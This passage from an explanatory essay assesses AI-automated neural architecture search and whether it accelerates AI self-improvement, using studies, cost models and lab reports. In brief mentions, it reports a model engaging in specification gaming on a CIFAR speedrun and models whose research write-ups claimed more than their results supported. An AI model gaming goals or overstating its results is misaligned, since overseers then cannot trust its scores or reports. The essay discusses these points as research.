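| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | 16.18 |

The best of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed architecture in the comparison. But the average lead across all five finalists was 0.56 points, and the top finalist led by only 0.25 points on the six new tests.

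Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet on a similar set of tests at 340 million parameters, but 0.58 points lower at 1.3 billion. Most of that deficit came from a single test of yes-or-no questions. Perplexity gives better evidence for the new designs because it averages over many predictions. All five finalists had lower perplexity than Mamba2, although one was lower by only 0.01.

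The finalists also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet, at 3,426 to 4,168 tokens per second compared with 5,063. Their peak memory use was 16 to 23 gigabytes, compared with 11 for DeltaNet. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more text in the time a finalist needed. Nobody has reported whether that would have closed the gap.

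Better low-level code, which ASI-Arch could not write, might remove some of the slowdown. The fitness score also did little to penalize slow designs. Speed counted only through the judge's opinion and a rule that stopped any run taking more than twice as long as the baseline.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about the ranking of the 105 designs in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*. They retrained 97 of the designs, once in standard form and once as spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through on-off pulses. The rankings of the two forms had a Kendall's tau of only 0.30, so about a third of the pairs of designs changed order.

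### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the components of each design by their source.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers in the knowledge base | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs used original ideas less often than the other designs did, and drew more often on lessons from earlier experiments. They mostly combined gates and convolutions, which Google's search had also added to the transformer in 2019, and seldom used unusual ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

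The classification is rough because it relies on one language model to interpret what another wrote. The label "original" is also generous, since it covers any idea that came from neither the knowledge base nor an earlier experiment, including ideas the model may have learned from human work during training.

In a later test, GPT-5.5 searched the literature and compiled the knowledge base itself. After 120 results, a run with this knowledge base had reached a total score of 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 and 2.43 in two runs that used the researchers' notes. The system could collect human ideas without help, but it still depended on those ideas.

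### Data, training rules and teams of agents

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two other parts of AI development. It also reprints ASI-Arch's results, but says the final models trained on 100 billion tokens, not the 15 billion reported in the ASI-Arch paper. The smaller figure is probably right, because the batch size and number of steps in the ASI-Arch paper imply just under 16 billion tokens.

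The first new task was cleaning training data. A language model wrote instructions for removing web-page debris, duplicates and other noise from a collection of 672 billion tokens. Testing each set of instructions took little computation, because a language model only had to rate 50 cleaned documents from 1 to 10. A model with 3 billion parameters then trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text and averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original text. The best human-made data set in the comparison reached 42.42.

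Nearly 90 percent of the 3.96-point gain came from four multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, common sense and medicine. When trained on the original text, the model had scored close to random guessing on all four. It may have learned more facts from the cleaned text, or learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The second task was to improve a rule for reinforcement learning. The baseline, GRPO, has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. One evolved rule instead compares each answer with every other answer in the group. The search tested candidate rules on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the best ones were then used to train a model with 14 billion.

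The largest reported gain, from 67.5 to 80.0 percent on a mathematics contest, probably reflects five more correct answers, since every score on that test is a multiple of 2.5. The same evolved rule raised scores on two other sets of mathematics problems by 3.6 and 5.0 points. These gains are larger than any from ASI-Arch's architectures, though they come from one model family and one kind of task.

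In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, returned to linear attention with a stronger model and a better-controlled comparison. They set up 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes. All the agents could also see a shared record of results. After each agent had taken one turn, the software gave the next turn to the agent with the highest value of

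average recent reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where *n* is the number of turns that the agent has had and *N* is the total for all agents, with older turns counting for less. The first term favors agents whose designs have improved on the best so far, and the second favors agents that have had few chances. The constant *c* sets the balance.

The search was limited to 80 turns and produced 63 trained models with about 150 million parameters each. Each candidate received roughly a hundred times as much training computation as one of ASI-Arch's. The researchers gave fewer tokens to designs that needed more computation per token, so that every model used the same total amount. They rejected designs that trained more than 20 percent slower than the baseline.

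The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 human design. The best new architecture, Context-First DeltaNet, supplements the baseline's matrix memory with a single vector that returns the same information for every query. When a prediction is wrong, the model corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to reduce the remaining error. The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 87 to 100 billion tokens.

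| Measure | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Best of three human designs | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 52.65% | 53.90% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts in a text | 66.86% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Finding facts in real documents | 32.52% | 33.17% | 33.41% |

The new design was best on every measure without using more computation, which makes this a cleaner result than ASI-Arch's. But its margins over the best human design are small. Its lead in finding planted facts shrank from 4 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4. On common-sense questions, it went from slightly behind the baseline to 1.9 points ahead.

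### Does the evolution itself matter?

Classical architecture searches often did little better than random search once both used the same search space. Gideoni and colleagues examined whether this was also true of code evolution by testing two simple methods. *Repeated sampling* prompts the language model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and prompts it to write new ones.

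The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat a purpose-built system when both had the same budget. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE is a system built for machine learning competitions.

| Tasks | Purpose-built system | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
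| Ten scheduling-type optimization problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Repeated sampling does so well because good solutions are far more common among a language model's drafts than among random programs. In AutoML-Zero's space, one random program in ten million could learn an easy task, whereas a program from a language model usually runs and often uses a sensible method. In the machine learning competitions, however, which are the tasks most similar to AI development, the model did need to see earlier attempts.

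How people stated the problem mattered more than the search method. For one mathematical bound, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

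Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the center. The system reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one with a plain prompt. This makes it hard to compare published systems. For example, ASI-Evolve scored 2.6360 on this problem after 17 rounds, while the older system OpenEvolve reached 2.6343 after 460, but the two used different language models and background knowledge.

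Noisy evaluations also caused problems when Gideoni and colleagues used code evolution to design procedures for answering contest mathematics questions. The search tended to pick candidates that had scored well by luck, and their accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better. Aging evolution was designed to deal with the same problem in AmoebaNet's search.

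Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, object that Gideoni's simple methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area. Their own method, Hill Sampling, turns repeated sampling into evolution with a single parent. Its only addition is to always show the language model the best program found so far, replacing that program whenever a new one scores at least as high.

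With the same number of attempts, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling at packing circles. It also found the best solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, though repeated sampling came close on average. The two methods did not differ significantly on a third problem. Using open models and eight GPUs, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on the first two problems by margins in the fourth and fifth decimal places.

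Beck and colleagues then added features of more elaborate systems, including archives of good programs, separate populations, rewards for variety, and prompts containing several parent programs. None of these significantly improved results on the Erdős problem, where the team tested them most thoroughly. Keeping the best program and building on it can therefore help, but the more complicated parts of evolutionary search may not.

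For architectures, the closest evidence is a comparison between ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, in which both systems used the same language model and had 120 attempts.

| | ASI-Arch | OpenEvolve | DeltaNet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that gave a valid architecture | 37.4% | 8.3% | |
| Lowest training loss | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.39 |
| Best average test score | 35.0% | 34.1% | 32.1% |

ASI-Arch scored higher than OpenEvolve on every measure, but both systems use evolution, so the comparison tests what ASI-Arch adds to it, namely the knowledge base, the code checks and the debugging step. ASI-Arch also chose its best result from about 45 valid architectures, while OpenEvolve had only ten, so some of its lead would have appeared even if its designs were no better on average. Neither this comparison nor the two studies of simple methods tried repeated sampling on language model architectures.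 Until someone does, it is unclear how much of ASI-Arch's progress came from selection and how much from sampling a well-informed model 1,773 times.

### Is the search still free of understanding?

Unlike random mutation, which comes with no explanation, ASI-Arch's language model gave a motivation for every design, and another prompt produced an analysis of why the result turned out as it did. If these explanations guide the search toward better designs, the process involves some understanding, but they might have no effect on the outcome.

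Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested this on the task of writing a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. An agent running on the open model GLM-4.7 had to follow the scientific method. It had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each change, then explain any difference between the prediction and the result.

The procedure seemed to work, since the agent produced a program that beat a standard tool and ran 11 times faster. Smith then followed a preregistered plan to remove parts of the procedure and see which mattered. He ran each of ten versions of the loop ten times, with 15 rounds per run. For comparison, Smith drew programs independently from the same model and calculated the expected score of the best of 15.

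| Method | Average best score during the search | Best program on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.803 | 0.877 |
| Minimal prompt with only the last attempt | 0.891 | 0.874 |
| Best of 15 independent drafts | 0.846 | 0.876 |

On new data, a perfect score is 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The search used a different scale, on which a program could score slightly above 1. During the search, the full procedure did worse than independent drafts, although it used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent drafts. The minimal prompt, which asked for no hypotheses, did best.

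The three methods were practically tied on new data, so the minimal loop's advantage came from fitting the small set of test problems used in the search. In one run of another version, the score on new data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the score used in the search increased. The search that produced Lion had often failed in the same way.

The agent's predictions were poor too. Depending on the version, between 32 and 61 percent of results fell within the range it had predicted. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the agent's predictions did not improve with experience. An agent that understood why its changes worked should have become better at predicting their effects.

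Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and recombine what they learned in training. The experiment covers only one biological problem and one model, weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so it can't rule out that explanations help a stronger model design neural networks.

The research-team study offers some evidence for that. One agent's design corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved perplexity but hurt the other two measures. A second agent considered this trade-off, reasoned about which memory should absorb the error first, and reversed the order to produce Context-First DeltaNet. The second agent seems to have learned from the first design's failure, but random mutation could also have swapped the two steps, and the study did not test whether the agents' reasons mattered.

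It did test whether the agents' knowledge and notes mattered. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement over the baseline. The best score was 0.54 without the profiles from different fields, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Liu and colleagues describe one run of each version, so chance may explain part of these gaps. If the effects are real, they fit Smith's results, because a profile gives an agent more to draw on, whereas Smith's procedure only prescribed how to reason.

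A language model can draw on techniques that have worked before, so its search is not blind in the way that AutoML-Zero's was. People discovered most of those techniques, and often understood them. There is much less evidence that the model's own explanations improve its designs. The explanations don't have to be correct, because a change proposed for the wrong reason still survives selection if it scores well.

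## Does search without understanding answer the claim that AI will become too complex to improve quickly?

Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that AI would improve slowly because people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Evolutionary search seems to skip that step, but that doesn't make progress fast. A search can succeed without understanding and still need too much computation, or it can find a design that doesn't speed up the next search.

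### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, was a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a *singularity* by 2045. The word has several meanings. The relevant one here is a runaway process in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent than themselves. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes long passages from the article and from Kurzweil's answer, and *Existential risk from AI* reproduces others. The argument has five steps:

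1. Kurzweil's forecast extends past trends, and no law of nature guarantees that a trend will continue.
2. Faster computers are not enough. Someone also has to write more capable software.
3. Writing that software requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which people have barely begun to acquire.
4. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. This is the complexity brake.
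5. Breakthroughs come irregularly, so nobody can count on a burst of discoveries to overcome the brake.

Allen and Greaves concluded that a singularity was a very long way off. Their argument depends most on the claim that "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". If that is wrong, AI could keep improving even if progress in understanding cognition became very slow. AI Impacts adds that their article gives too little evidence to show how fast either brain science or AI was progressing.

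Kurzweil answered the point about trends by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very well. He thought the overall trend in technology was similarly predictable, even though individual inventors are not. When one technology nears its limit, as vacuum tubes once did, researchers work harder on the next.

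He also argued that the brain is less complicated than it looks. It has about 100 trillion connections, but by his estimate the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design. If the figure is 50 million bytes, there is one bit for every 250,000 connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one and must rely on repeated patterns.

However, a short design can be hard to find. Lion's rule fits in a few lines, yet Google used about 3,000 TPU-days to find it. The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but we can infer little from it about how much searching it took to find them.

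Kurzweil agreed that researchers need to know how each type of neuron works and how groups of neurons connect. But he added that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", and the language models built since then support him. Someone who thinks complexity will slow AI progress could still make the weaker claim that engineers have to understand their own systems to keep improving them, but evolutionary search challenges that claim too.

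### Evolution as a route to AI

Cannon's reply to Allen relied on brain scanning, which needs a brain to copy, but evolution had no brain to copy. The philosopher David Chalmers, who had evolved learning rules in 1990, argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Chalmers also gives a reason to think that artificial evolution wouldn't stop at the human level. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If artificial evolution produced a human-level AI, engineers could improve the evolutionary algorithm and let it run for longer. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

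Chalmers lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have needed a history too complex to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to rule out, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens. He also acknowledges that artificial evolution, like other routes to AI, had repeatedly fallen short of optimistic predictions.

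*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) turned the idea into a research program. An AI-generating algorithm would automatically learn as much as possible of the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the training tasks. Clune stresses that evolution is only one way to run the outer search and that gradients might also work. But his best evidence is that Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence once, which no other approach has done.

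Clune's other evidence is the history of machine learning. Engineers once wrote programs by hand to detect edges and textures in images, and after 2012 networks that learned such features from data replaced them. Clune expected the same to happen to hand-designed architectures, and pointed out that searched networks held the records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This evidence is weaker now, because hand-designed vision transformers later overtook searched networks at the largest sizes.

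Clune concedes that natural evolution used an enormous amount of computation and that designing AI by hand takes less. Under his proposal, researchers would not need to understand intelligence, but they would need to understand evolution well enough to work out which of its features mattered and reproduce them with far less computation.

The reply from blind search thus combines three claims:

- Search can find designs that work without anyone understanding them.
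- Someone can afford to run the search.
- Each success makes the next search cheaper.

There is good evidence that search can work without understanding. AutoML-Zero repeatedly evolved a learning-rate rule that its creators could not explain, and Google published Lion before its mathematical theory had been worked out. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to treat understanding as a precondition for improving AI. But their conclusion was about how quickly AI can improve, which depends on whether the searches are affordable and whether their gains compound.

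### What would a search for large models cost?

The cost of a search is easiest to compare with the cost of training one full-size model:

cost in full training runs = number of candidates × size of each test

The size of a test here means its share of the computation in a full training run. The AmoebaNet search tried 20,000 candidates. A search that large would use as much computation as two full runs if each test used one ten-thousandth of a run, and as much as 20,000 if each candidate needed a full run. For a model that costs $100 million to train, the search would cost $200 million in the first case and $2 trillion in the second.

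A company could have enough compute to run the less intensive search and guard against mistakes by retesting. It might retest the best 200 candidates at a hundredth of full size, which takes as much compute as two full-size runs, and then train the best two at full size, which takes two more. Including the initial search, the total is equivalent to six full-size runs. But this works only if a good design passes the first test.

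Suppose only two of the 20,000 candidates would beat the current design at full size, and the small test passes 90 percent of good candidates and 1 percent of the others. On average, 1.8 good candidates and 200 bad ones pass. Training all of them at full size would take about 202 runs, a hundred times as much compute as the search, so the company needs the middle stage to narrow them down. If the small test passes only 10 percent of good candidates, it has an 81 percent chance of rejecting both, and no later test can recover them.

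### Do large gains show up in small tests?

Lion's advantage on language shrank in larger models, so small tests can overstate a design's value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that many improvements in training efficiency depend on scale. Developers who kept increasing their computing power became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who stayed small gained far less. Small tests can therefore also understate the value of an innovation, and researchers may have to use a lot of compute before they can recognize it.

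Suppose that a new method's advantage over the old one grows with the tenth root of the computation used. If both need the same amount of computation in a test at one ten-thousandth of full size, the result gives no basis for keeping the new method, even though the old one would need 2.5 times as much computation at full size.

Earlier work had found little sign of this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and considered whether new algorithms had changed how quickly performance improves with more parameters or data. It concluded that this effect was probably negligible and left it out of its main estimates. If that were right, most gains found in small models would carry over to large ones. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that newer evidence shows conclusively that progress has mostly favored large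 scales.

The same paper illustrates the difference with two formulas. Let *C* be an AI system's capability, *A* the quality of its algorithms and *T* the compute used in training. Economists usually assume

C = A × T

In an extreme case of progress that favors large scales, the formula would instead be

C = min(A, T) × T

If *A* and *T* are both 100, the two formulas give the same capability, 10,000. If a search, or many AI researchers, then raises *A* to 1,000, the usual formula gives 100,000. The other still gives 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithm. Under the second formula, a search that tests candidates at *T* = 100 would also score the old and new algorithms the same. It would have to test at a larger scale, where each test takes more compute.

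Proponents have two good answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they kept increasing compute. Had compute stayed fixed, they might have found other improvements instead. The second answer is Muon. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it came out of research on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it cut training time by 21 percent. Developers now train very large models with it. A small-scale test therefore identified a valuable design, although people had invented it and later had to adapt it for larger models.

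### Rare solutions, and goals that mislead

A search also costs more when good designs are rarer. The table shows the cost of random search at four densities of good designs: one in five (the DARTS space), two in 20,000 (the earlier example), and one in 10 million and one in a trillion (both from AutoML-Zero).

| Good candidates | Average number of draws | Full runs, if each test is one ten-thousandth of a run | Full runs, if each test is a full run |
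|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 trillion |

If evolution needed 10,000 times fewer candidates, as it sometimes did in AutoML-Zero, the small tests in the last row would take as much compute as 10,000 full runs instead of 100 million, which is still far too much. Nobody knows what fraction of designs would improve today's largest models, and that fraction depends on the search space. People have usually kept the compute manageable by building search spaces full of good designs, which requires knowing what works.

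People also choose what to select for, and Clune explains why an obvious goal can fail. Selecting bacteria for their scores on an IQ test would never produce human intelligence, because every bacterium would fail equally, leaving no differences to select on. A goal can also lead people away from the work needed to reach it. Engineers rewarded for heating food faster would not have developed radar, yet the microwave oven came from radar research.

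Clune's preferred remedy is to have a program invent the tasks as well. In one experiment, called POET, simulated robots learned to cross obstacle courses while the program made altered copies of the courses. The program discarded new courses that were too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them, and a robot from one course could replace the robot on another if it did better there. This sometimes let robots improve again after they had stopped. But people had let the program vary only the hills, the gaps and the height of the tree stumps, so it could never produce a course that required swimming or chess. Clune did not know what score would make such a program keep inventing useful tasks.

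Chalmers expects designers to escape dead ends by what he calls hill-leaping, which means seeing a promising region some distance away and jumping to it. Random mutation doesn't involve this kind of foresight. A designer with such foresight has some idea of what lies in the distant region, which is a kind of understanding.

### Has one search made the next one cheaper?

For progress to speed up, the gains from search have to lower the cost of further gains. A simple way to write this is

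cost of next gain = cost of last gain × h × (1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of the search cost that the last gain saves, and *h* is how many times harder the next gain is to find. If a gain halves the cost of searching, the next can be up to twice as hard to find before costs rise. If it saves 1 percent, the next can be only about 1 percent harder. The complexity brake amounts to a claim that *h* is well above 1 and that the savings won't make up for it.

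There are few examples of one search helping another. The clearest early one is AmoebaNet's list of operations, which left out five of NASNet's 13 because the earlier search had never used them. With 20 operations to choose in each architecture, this made the search space about 16,000 times smaller. It didn't reduce the computing the search needed, though, because the AmoebaNet team still trained 20,000 candidates, as many as the NASNet team had. A person also had to notice which operations had gone unused and edit the list.

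AmoebaNet-A and Lion seem to have been end products. People used AmoebaNet-A to classify images and Lion to train models, and there is no sign that either reduced the computation needed for a later search. Better results came from work aimed at reducing the computation needed for training. Clune describes networks that learn, through gradient descent rather than evolution, to generate training data for other networks. The data looked like nonsense to people, but a network trained on it learned to read handwritten digits four times as fast as one trained on real examples. Clune lists this among the techniques that could speed up architecture search.

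AlphaEvolve comes closest to a closed loop, since it runs on Gemini and found a way to train Gemini with 1 percent less computing time. Halving that time would take 69 such discoveries, each saving 1 percent of what was left, and the easiest savings will probably come first.

Other examples of AI speeding up AI show larger gains on narrower tasks. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 a system called TTT-Discover made one piece of low-level code more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. The nanoGPT contest lists four recent improvements made with help from AI systems.

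*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training a network to 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on a single GPU. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the best existing solution. Architecture search needs something similar, because training small networks faster makes each candidate faster to test. But the title also mentions *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in an unintended way. If a search adopted such a shortcut, it would score candidates faster, but the scores would be worse at predicting how well the candidates perform.

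A more direct approach would be to select AI systems for how well they improve AI, but each test would take a lot of computing. OpenRSI, a project that sets AI agents to work on realistic model development, lists 18,432 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for one run of its pre-training task. That is 768 GPU-days, about a quarter of the GPU-days used in the entire AmoebaNet search, and on much faster chips. Testing 20,000 candidate agents this way would keep 42,000 H100s busy for a year, and only the largest AI companies could spare that many. The results might still not hold for full-size models, because the models in the task have at most about 2.5 billion parameters.

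### How much AI research does AI do now?

To speed up AI research, companies use language models, which draw on what people have already learned, instead of relying on blind search. This gives proponents a better reply to the complexity brake, because Allen and Greaves assumed that people would do all the understanding. An AI system that can read every paper, or test many explanations at once, might keep understanding more after people had reached their limits.

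The models' abilities are growing fast. The research organization METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026, an increase of about 1,440-fold. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

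AI systems are also starting to train other AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training after a fairly vague instruction. But Luna is smaller than Sol, and a self-improvement loop needs a system that can produce something better than itself. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had yet achieved full self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for.

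Models do much worse when they must come up with a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. In the published method, which humans developed, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. In their write-ups, the models claimed more than their results supported.

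AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's researchers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both pieces of work. According to the article, agents have done best on tasks where success is easy to check. Evolutionary search has the same limitation because it needs a score.

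Both tests are small and used models that newer ones have overtaken. Reports from inside the companies cover far more work but are harder to check, and they seem to disagree. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, and people supervised the work. A month later, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

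The two reports are compatible, because the share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude did its 26 percent instantly and without supervision, while people did the remaining 74 percent at their old speed. The work would then take 74 percent as long, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If the slowest step is waiting for computers to finish experiments, the gain would be smaller. The gain could be larger if AI let the company try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

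Any figure for AI's share also depends on how one divides the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Counting tasks equally would give a different share from weighting them by the hours people spend on them, and neither method would show which task was delaying the rest.

Google DeepMind also sets two formal thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that greatly speeds it up. FutureSearch notes that the company listed both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model, and estimates a chance of about 30 percent that a crossing will be reported by late 2027. But the company's view may be shifting. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor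 in the lab's recent gains.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect diminishing returns to stop rapid improvement. Chalmers regards them as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. If every generation gained 10 percent, intelligence would increase more than tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers thinks the second pattern is more plausible, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they can design.

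Google's October report fits the sceptics' view better. If AI does far more of the work than it did a year ago but progress continues at the same pace, either the work it took over was not limiting progress, or each new gain has become harder to find. Proponents can answer that most of the automation is only months old, and that models built with its help take time to train.
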